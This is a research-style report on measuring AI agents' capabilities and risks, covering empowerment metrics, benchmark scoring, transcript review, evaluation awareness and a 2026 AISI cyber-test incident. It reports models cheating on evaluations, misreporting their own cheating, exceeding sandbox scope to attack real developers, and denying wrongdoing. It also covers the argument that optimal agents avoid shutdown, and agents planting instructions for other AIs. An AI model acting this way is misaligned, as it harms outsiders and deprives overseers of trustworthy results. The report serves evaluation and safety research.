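Jung and colleagues use a simple example to explain why empowerment takes the maximum instead of assuming that the agent chooses at random. An agent has 100 actions. The first 99 lead to one state, and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses every action equally often, it ends up in the first state 99% of the time. The mutual information is then

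0.99 × ln(1/0.99) + 0.01 × ln(1/0.01) ≈ 0.056 nats

which Jung and colleagues give as about 0.05. A nat is a unit like the bit but with natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. To find the capacity, one lets the agent choose the odd action half the time and any of the others the other half. The mutual information rises to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the agent really has two options.

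Random choice can be even more misleading for longer plans. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent can secure either of two distinct outcomes, but many sequences of actions lead into a trap. With one step, random choice correctly gives two effective options. With five steps, there are 32 possible sequences, and random choice gives only 1.14 effective options, although the capacity still corresponds to two.

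Adding a single permission can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has 99 tools that leave the outside world unchanged, and the operator adds one that unlocks a door. A measure that assumed random tool use would barely increase, while the capacity would rise from zero to one bit. Capacity is the better measure if a hostile user could tell the agent to unlock the door.

But the increase is this large only because the agent had no choice before. If it could already bring about 1,000 distinct outcomes, one more would add log₂(1001/1000), or about 0.0014 bits. That figure would be the same whether the new outcome was sending a birthday card or cutting off a hospital's electricity. A permission adds much more when it multiplies the agent's existing options. For example, if an agent can write any of 1,000 messages and a new permission lets it choose among 8 recipients, it gains 3 bits.

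Calculating the capacity is practical only for small systems. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal probabilities for all actions. It then repeatedly raises the probability of actions whose outcomes differ most from the average, until the result stops changing. The computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences. The taxi has 216 sequences of three actions but over 60 million of ten. A language model agent can type almost any text, so nobody could list all its actions.

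### POWER and causal entropic forces

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define an agent's power by how well it could achieve many different goals. Each goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state of the world a value. Their measure, POWER, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward a perfect agent could expect for a given goal, starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, so subtracting it leaves what the agent can still gain. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

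Suppose an agent makes one permanent choice among k outcomes, and each outcome's value for a random goal is independently and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent's POWER is the average value of the best outcome, which is k/(k + 1). This is 2/3 with 2 outcomes and 8/9 with 8. Each additional option adds less, because the agent probably already has a good one.

Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour for most goals tends to keep options open. For example, an agent that is switched off can reach only one outcome, so for most goals an agent would do better to stay on. The proof concerns agents that act optimally, so it is not direct evidence about what a trained language model would do.

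The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a related quantity in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They consider all the paths a system might follow over some period and calculate the entropy of those paths, meaning how widely the possible futures spread out. A *causal entropic force* pushes the system towards states where this entropy is greater:

F = T × ∇S

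where S is the path entropy, ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In one of their simulations, the force swung a pole upright on a moving cart and kept it balanced there, since an upright pole can go on to move in more ways than a hanging one.

The table shows the three quantities for an agent facing one permanent choice. In the last row, a random draw picks one of the 8 outcomes, and the agent cannot influence the result. The entropy figures assume that all paths are equally likely.

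| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 outcome possible | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Agent chooses between 2 outcomes | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Agent chooses among 8 outcomes | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| Chance picks 1 of 8 outcomes | 0 bits | 0.50 | 3 bits |

Path entropy is a poor measure of an agent's control because it counts futures that differ only by luck. Empowerment and POWER both exclude them. With POWER, an evaluator can also give more weight to some goals, such as those of the attackers in a threat model. But the evaluator then has to decide which goals matter, and writing a list of goals is nearly as much work as writing a list of tasks.

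### How EELMA estimates a language model agent's empowerment

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that works from records of what an agent saw and did. It has five steps:

1. *Collect runs.* The researchers record the agent's observations and actions, such as the text of a web page and the button it clicked. For each step, they also pick a later observation from the same run. They choose at random how far ahead to look, with nearby steps more likely.
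2. *Turn the text into numbers.* A language model and a small added network convert each observation or action into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two descriptions of the same situation should get similar numbers even if the wording differs.
3. *Predict without the action.* A neural network receives the current observation and learns to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also includes observations from other runs. Because the network learns by comparing right and wrong answers, researchers call this a *contrastive* method.
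4. *Predict with the action.* The network learns the same task when it also receives the action that the agent took.
5. *Subtract.* If the action makes the future easier to predict, the score from step 4 will be higher than the score from step 3. The average difference is the estimate of empowerment.

The scores are logarithms of probability ratios, so the difference approximates

log [P(later observation | current observation, action) / P(later observation | current observation)]

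In an example with invented numbers, an agent on a login page gets into the administrator's panel in 10% of all runs that reach the page. After it types the correct password, it gets in 80% of the time. Getting in therefore contributes log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits, and staying out contributes log₂(0.2/0.9), or about −2.2 bits. The weighted average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.2, so typing the password is worth about 2 bits. An action that left the chance of getting in at 10% would be worth 0 bits.

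Song and colleagues call their measure *effective empowerment* because it uses the choices the agent actually makes instead of the best possible ones. It therefore reflects the agent's skill as well as its circumstances. Two models with the same tools have the same channel capacity, but the one that uses the tools purposefully should have higher effective empowerment.

This choice brings back the problem in Jung and colleagues' example. An agent that takes the one unusual action 1% of the time has an effective empowerment of about 0.05 nats, although the capacity is 0.69 nats. EELMA could therefore miss a dangerous permission that the agent rarely uses. It measures something between capability and propensity. To find out the most an agent could do, an evaluator still has to direct the agent to try.

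### Checking the estimates in simple games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games in which they could also calculate effective empowerment directly from the game's states. In one, an agent moves around a grid that contains boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The estimates for individual states agreed well with the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

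The grid game comes close to testing a single permission, the ability to push boxes. When immovable boxes shut the agent in, it could only move between two squares, and its empowerment was very low. When it was allowed to push the boxes, its empowerment was higher than even that of an agent with an open route between fixed boxes.

EELMA also detected differences in skill. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the agents' rewards. It also reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the available moves were the same.

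The evidence is mixed on whether EELMA's estimates stay accurate when wording varies. When another model rephrased the descriptions of the grid, the average estimate was 0.155 bits, close to the true value of 0.134. In one test on the Tower of Hanoi with rephrased descriptions, the average estimate was 0.025 bits, far below the true value of 0.295. The text that agents encounter in real use, such as emails and web pages, varies far more in wording than either game.

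### Results on websites

The researchers then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents do jobs such as finding the price range of a printer. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which are now old. They compared empowerment with *discounted reward*, which gives a success less credit the more steps it took.

On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment tended to earn more discounted reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, reward did not rise with empowerment. Song and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty there was reasoning about prices, so moving freely around the site helped little. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. The high correlations also call for some caution because each comes from just four models, and two random rankings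 of four models would match perfectly 1 time in 24.

The choice of discounted reward also matters, as a comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows.

| Site | GPT-4o success rate | o3 success rate | GPT-4o empowerment | o3 empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Shop administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
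| Reddit | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |

GPT-4o had more empowerment on every site, but o3 completed more tasks on three of them. o3 usually took longer, which lowered its discounted reward. Speed matters much less to an attacker who can leave an agent running overnight than it may to a customer waiting for an answer. An evaluator who judged by empowerment would have ranked o3 as less capable even on the three sites where it completed more tasks.

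Simpler measures that don't require a specified goal did worse. For example, the variety of pages an agent visited had a correlation of 0.16 with discounted reward across the 16 combinations. An agent that clicks at random can visit many pages, but its individual choices don't reliably lead to particular pages, and EELMA is designed to detect that difference.

### The login experiment

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could identify when an agent gains access to more of a system. They changed the shop administration site so that agents started logged out and had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. They describe this page as hidden, but the standard WebArena prompt in their appendix includes its address, so finding it may have been easy.

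GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs even with the memory, so its runs include no successful login from which to measure how much power the password gives.

In the GPT-4o runs, typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure is an approximation error. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, which averaged 0.154 bits when valid and −0.112 bits when invalid. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant, but there were only 22 invalid username entries.

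This result is promising because nobody had told EELMA that logging in was important. But averages don't show how often the score catches a real change in access or how often it raises a false alarm, and an operator would need to know both to monitor for such moments. The experiment also compares valid logins with failed ones, whereas a monitor would have to distinguish a login from thousands of ordinary clicks.

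### When high empowerment is misleading

On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, EELMA ranked agents built on three sizes of Qwen2.5 in opposite orders in the airline and retail settings. In the airline setting, the agents passed 28% to 34% of tasks. Empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, and so did discounted reward. In the retail setting, the agents passed only 3% to 7% of tasks, and empowerment fell as model size rose. The smaller models made up many kinds of invalid tool call, and because each led predictably to its own error message, EELMA counted the mistakes as influence.

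An evaluator could catch this problem by looking at task scores, which were close to zero. The problem would be harder to spot in a new environment without any tasks, which is where a measure that needs no task list would be most useful.

Empowerment was also misleadingly high for Qwen2.5-32B on the Reddit tasks. In about 40% of its runs, the agent left the simulated site for outside websites, most often the real Reddit, which gave it a wide variety of new pages to visit but didn't help with the tasks. Song and colleagues treat the result as inflated, which is right if the aim is to predict task performance. For a safety evaluator, the high figure was more useful than a task score, which would have shown only that the agent failed. The high figure reflected freedom of action that the test's designers had not meant to give the agent.

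Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not capture an agent's influence on the beliefs and decisions of others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on charity donations, participants chose how much to give after their conversation with the AI ended. The donation would never appear in the agent's observations, so EELMA could not count it, even though the AI was much better than professional canvassers at getting people to give.

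Having more options is also different from having better ones. Song and colleagues note that someone negotiating a salary may be better off with one strong job offer than with several poor ones. An attacker could likewise gain more from one route to a power station's controls than from access to a thousand personal blogs.

A hypothetical company with 16 customer records and 4 outside contacts shows why counting outcomes can't replace a threat model. An agent that can only open a record has 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits. An agent that can only send a standard greeting to a contact has 4, or 2 bits. An agent with both permissions that can send any record to any contact has 64, or 6 bits. Because 6 is the sum of 4 and 2, the empowerment calculation shows no interaction between the permissions. But only the agent with both can leak a customer's data, so a factorial test of data theft would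 show a large interaction.

### What empowerment can add to task scores

A low empowerment score is weak evidence of safety. The theoretical link between empowerment and success, which Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work, is an inequality:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here β describes how strongly the agent prefers actions that bring more reward, and e is about 2.718. The average covers many possible goals and includes a bonus for varied behaviour. If the assumptions hold, an agent with high empowerment must do well on average. But an agent with low empowerment might do well too, because the inequality sets no upper limit on reward. The assumptions are also strong, and include that all goals are equally likely and that the agent can reach every state. Attackers' goals are not all equally likely, and an agent that is good at only one very harmful task could have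 a low average.

EELMA also depends on tasks more than its description as a goal-free measure suggests. The calculation uses no goals or rewards, but the agent needs a reason to act while the researchers record it. WebArena had too few tasks for this, so Song and colleagues added goals written by a language model. If no goal gives the agent a reason to try a permission, that permission's effect on empowerment may never appear. Testers therefore still need varied goals, but they don't need a way to grade success on each one, which is often the expensive part.

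Empowerment is therefore most useful for deciding what to investigate further. A tester could run the same model on the same goals with and without a new permission, then follow up any large rise in empowerment with tests for specific harms. High empowerment combined with poor task performance is also worth investigating, since the cause could range from nonsense tool calls to an agent that has left its test environment. If the tester is already running the agent, the extra cost is small. For WebArena, estimating empowerment added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs.

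Nobody can yet say how many bits of empowerment would make an agent too dangerous to release. The estimates depend on the time horizon and on how well the embeddings represent the agent's surroundings, so 0.5 bits may not mean the same thing in two different environments. The three OpenAI models in the WebArena experiment completed at most about 17% of the tasks on any site, so researchers would need to test much stronger agents to learn whether empowerment still tracks performance when agents rarely fail. A factorial experiment with real permissions would show whether empowerment rises when an agent is given the permissions that matter.

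## Scoring runs and reading transcripts

In a long test, an agent may issue thousands of commands, but the evaluator gives the whole run one mark, usually pass or fail. The *transcript* is the full record of the run, including the agent's instructions, its reasoning and commands, and the output of each tool. An agent that copied the answer from a website can get the same mark as one that worked it out, and the evaluator can usually tell them apart only by reading the transcript.

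### How a run becomes a number

Evaluators score runs in three main ways:

- *Automatic checks.* A program compares the result with the expected one, for example by running tests on a piece of code. These checks are cheap and consistent, but they cover only what the designer thought of. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a well-known coding benchmark.
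- *Partial credit.* The evaluator counts how many steps the agent completed, as AISI does in The Last Ones. However, an agent that finds an unexpected route may miss steps that earn credit.
- *Judges.* A person or a language model reads the work and grades it. Judges can assess work that has no single right answer, such as a research plan, but people disagree about borderline cases, and a model may misread the transcript or the grading rules.

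### Scores that are too high

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended work. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published evaluations. Web-browsing agents found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Coding agents looked up a later version of the software, in which its developers had fixed the bug. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the code, but it read text files instead. Other agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

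CAISI divides such cases into *solution contamination*, in which the model gets hold of the answer, and *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In CAISI's logs, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. CAISI identified four Cybench cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Cheating at these rates hardly changes an average score, but it could matter a lot on a very hard task that no model has solved without cheating.

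In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tasks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the sample as five models with 475 runs each. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI counts all attempts to cheat, while CAISI's percentages count only successful ones, so the two sets of results are not comparable. AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

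It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and thinks that training methods matter more. NIST, which houses CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers made versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tended to exploit flaws only slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, and the size of this effect varied a lot between models.

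### Scores that are too low

Broken tests often make agents look worse than they are. According to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for at least half of the failed tasks in some evaluations. In one cybersecurity test, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%. A scoring bug in a set of METR's tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5 on another benchmark. Refusals also lower scores, and some are hard to spot because the model stops working on the task without explaining why.

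Kirgis and colleagues then examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. They used results from 13 models, scored by *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts has an estimated pass^5 of 21/252, or about 8%, and an estimated pass@5 of 100%. Pass^k suits a company that needs an agent to be right every time, while pass@k suits an attacker who needs one success.

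To find faulty tasks, the researchers looked for ones that agents almost never solved, or that more capable agents failed more often. Two language models reviewed the transcripts, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

- Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy. Some, for example, expected the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel.
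- Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had errors in the database, tools or grading.

When the researchers removed these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But the researchers started their search from tasks that agents failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same 25, so most of the faults don't depend on one group's judgement.

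Even the corrected score did not reflect a difference that would matter to an airline choosing between models. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

A large evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so evaluators use language models to look for suspicious runs. CAISI gives its reviewer models the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates, from 1 to 10, its confidence that a problem occurred and points to the relevant messages. CAISI reports a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

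The airline tasks show how accurate such reviewers can be. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that have a real problem, and *recall* is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 of 25 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 of 25 | 73% | 96% |

These reviewers would be useful for choosing what people should read, but too unreliable to make the final decision. Removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would discard 12 sound ones.

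Which errors matter depends on the purpose. If an evaluator is looking for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend prioritising high recall, because people can easily dismiss a few false alarms. If the aim is to estimate how common a behaviour is, missed cases and false alarms both matter. Reviewers also need the agent's complete instructions, since they can't tell whether it broke a rule they haven't seen. The evaluator should then compare the labels with the scores, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs hasn't inflated the result.

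Asking the tested model about its behavior is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Kirgis and colleagues defend using language models to check other language models against the objection that this only moves the problem to the checking model. They argue that spotting a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and costs less than running more tests. This is reasonable as long as people check a sample of the labels. Better benchmark design would reduce the need for checking, but designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent might find.

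### Three time horizons for one model

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. For example, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
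|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task does the model complete within the rules, given how often it cheats? |
| No result (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long a task does it complete in the runs where it keeps to the rules? |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | How long a task can it get past the scorer by any means? |

A hypothetical example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task would be beyond the agent's 50% time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it if cheating counts as success.

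METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This can understate capability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, a cheating run is not an attempt at the task, so dropping it seems right in principle. But a model may cheat mostly when honest work is going badly, and then the remaining runs overstate its capability. Dropping runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

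Counting cheating as success can mislead even someone who cares only about results, because much of the cheating relied on features of the test, such as a hidden answer, that would not exist if a company asked for new software. Finding an unintended way in can still be a dangerous skill, but a time horizon for software tasks measures it poorly.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it counted them, and the highest estimate was far beyond the range that its tasks can be used to measure reliably. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change to the test might have produced a different horizon.

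METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

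METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A lower measured cheating rate in a later model could mean that the model had improved or that it had learned to avoid detection.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize tests when asked. The models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each one, they answered up to five questions, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or to grade it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

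The researchers summarised each model's results with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model did best.

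The figures depend on the method. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, so a careless comparison could partly measure writing style. Different questions worked best for different models, and using the same questions for all of them lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

A model may recognise a test when asked but not mention it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards, while Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for suspicious remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

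*SayDo* (November 2026) looked for such remarks from models controlling simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where their reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes with a single reply, but only 6% of episodes in which they acted and received feedback. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

Awareness of being tested affects capability results less directly than propensity results. An agent that takes over a simulated network when instructed has shown that it can, even if it knew the network was fake. A capability score can still be too low if the model deliberately underperforms, or too high if it exploits its knowledge of the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a case in which a model recognised a web-research benchmark and retrieved the answer key.

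A propensity test, however, is meant to show what a model would do when the consequences are real, and a model that knows they aren't may behave differently. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since it might arise more often in tasks where the danger is obvious. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide better evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.

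The error depends on how often the model suspects a test. If a model with DeepSeek's two rates suspected a test in 19% of episodes, its measured rate of unsafe acts would be 0.19 × 24 + 0.81 × 39, or about 36%, which is only 3 points below its 39% rate when it doesn't suspect one. The error would be larger if the model often suspected a test without writing it down. Awareness can also make a model behave worse, because it may think harmful actions in a simulation don't matter.

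### What zero successes can show

An agent that fails 20 times in a row may still succeed on the next attempt. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the true rate:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 runs succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, so "0 out of 20" is weak evidence of safety when an attacker can easily try many times.

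| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs without a success. If one run succeeds, the evaluator needs 473 runs in total. When no runs succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

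The same calculation applies to rare misbehaviour, but evaluators also have to allow for cases their reviewers miss. If a reviewer detects 80% of cheating attempts and the true rate is 1%, the reviewer would detect cheating in only 0.8% of runs. The evaluator would therefore need 373 runs with no detections, rather than 299, to claim a true rate below 1%.

Like any negative result, these limits hold only for the conditions tested.

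### Lessons from a joint test by government institutes

Government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran into many of these problems in a joint exercise on testing agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). One part of the exercise tested whether two agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The other tested two openly available models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking challenges. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods rather than rank the models.

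Model judges needed checking in every language. One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while the human graders failed it for partly complying. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders.

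The exercise also showed how an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. When a file or web page contained hidden malicious instructions, the agents resisted them more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they also failed to use many of the translated tools. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An evaluator can detect this problem by recording whether the agent refused, ignored the instructions, or tried to follow them and failed. Seah and colleagues also recommend reporting each type of scenario separately, because an agent should refuse a request for fraud but not an ordinary request.

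Faulty environments affected many of the hacking tests. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Agents could still solve most of the affected tasks another way, so the percentages don't show how many failures the faults caused. The institutes recommend checking that agents have everything they need, and considering whether to leave out tasks where faults repeatedly cause failures.

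They also recommend trying a few representative tasks first to choose the settings for each model. One model often ran out of tokens on Cybench, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved its results, because it kept repeating approaches that had already failed. Since newer models benefit from much larger limits, evaluators have to find the limit above which a comparable model's results on the same tasks barely improve.

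The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. That may justify stopping at five attempts when comparing averages, but not when looking for rare successes, because five failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%.

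## Keeping realistic tests from harming real systems

A criminal attacking a company can search the web, download software and write to the company's employees. A tester who wants to find out whether an agent could do the same has reason to give it internet access and switch off the safeguards that might block the attempt. These changes make the test more like a real attack, but they also make it easier for the agent to harm people outside the test.

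Testers usually contain an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it. In 2025, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned that, without adequate protection, testing agents that can run any code could endanger critical systems. A sandbox with an open internet connection protects the tester's other computers but does little to protect other people's.

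### AISI's July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team then found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and searched the transcripts for similar behaviour.

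AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent attempting a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for targets because keywords and domain names happened to match. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing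 and replaced the code with a new malicious version, which the maintainer refused to approve.

Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to read. One left accounts and written advice in public for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs influenced each other, 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way on its own. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent set up a server on the public internet to attack a machine in the range, and tried to recover accounts with credentials another agent had left behind. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying the server did not work and there was no evidence anyone else's system had connected to it.

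AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A member of the public opened the malicious code, but suspected what it was and used an isolated environment. The agents had been active since 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July because one of them used an anonymity network. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

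### Why the agents attacked outsiders

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish the task and kept looking for other routes when the intended one failed. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, because it had thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions. It also had no real-time monitoring of the runs, and it concedes that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved.

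The misconfigured prompts explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The missing instructions may not fully explain it either. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reports that, according to OpenAI, both actions by its agent involved going online in ways the main prompt prohibited. Both accounts can be true if the prompt restricted some uses of the internet and did not mention others.

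An agent that knowingly attacks a stranger is much more dangerous than one that mistakes the stranger for part of an exercise. Designing the exercise better can address that mistake. In August, AISI described the evidence about what the agents believed as mixed. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, the Mythos 5 agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers were still part of the test.

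AISI investigated this further and published the results on 23 October. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the actions so far, then either let the model continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, the summary stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It sometimes wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never made the opposite mistake. A model that was merely confused should make some errors in both directions, and fewer errors as the evidence improves, so AISI calls the pattern *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards continuing.

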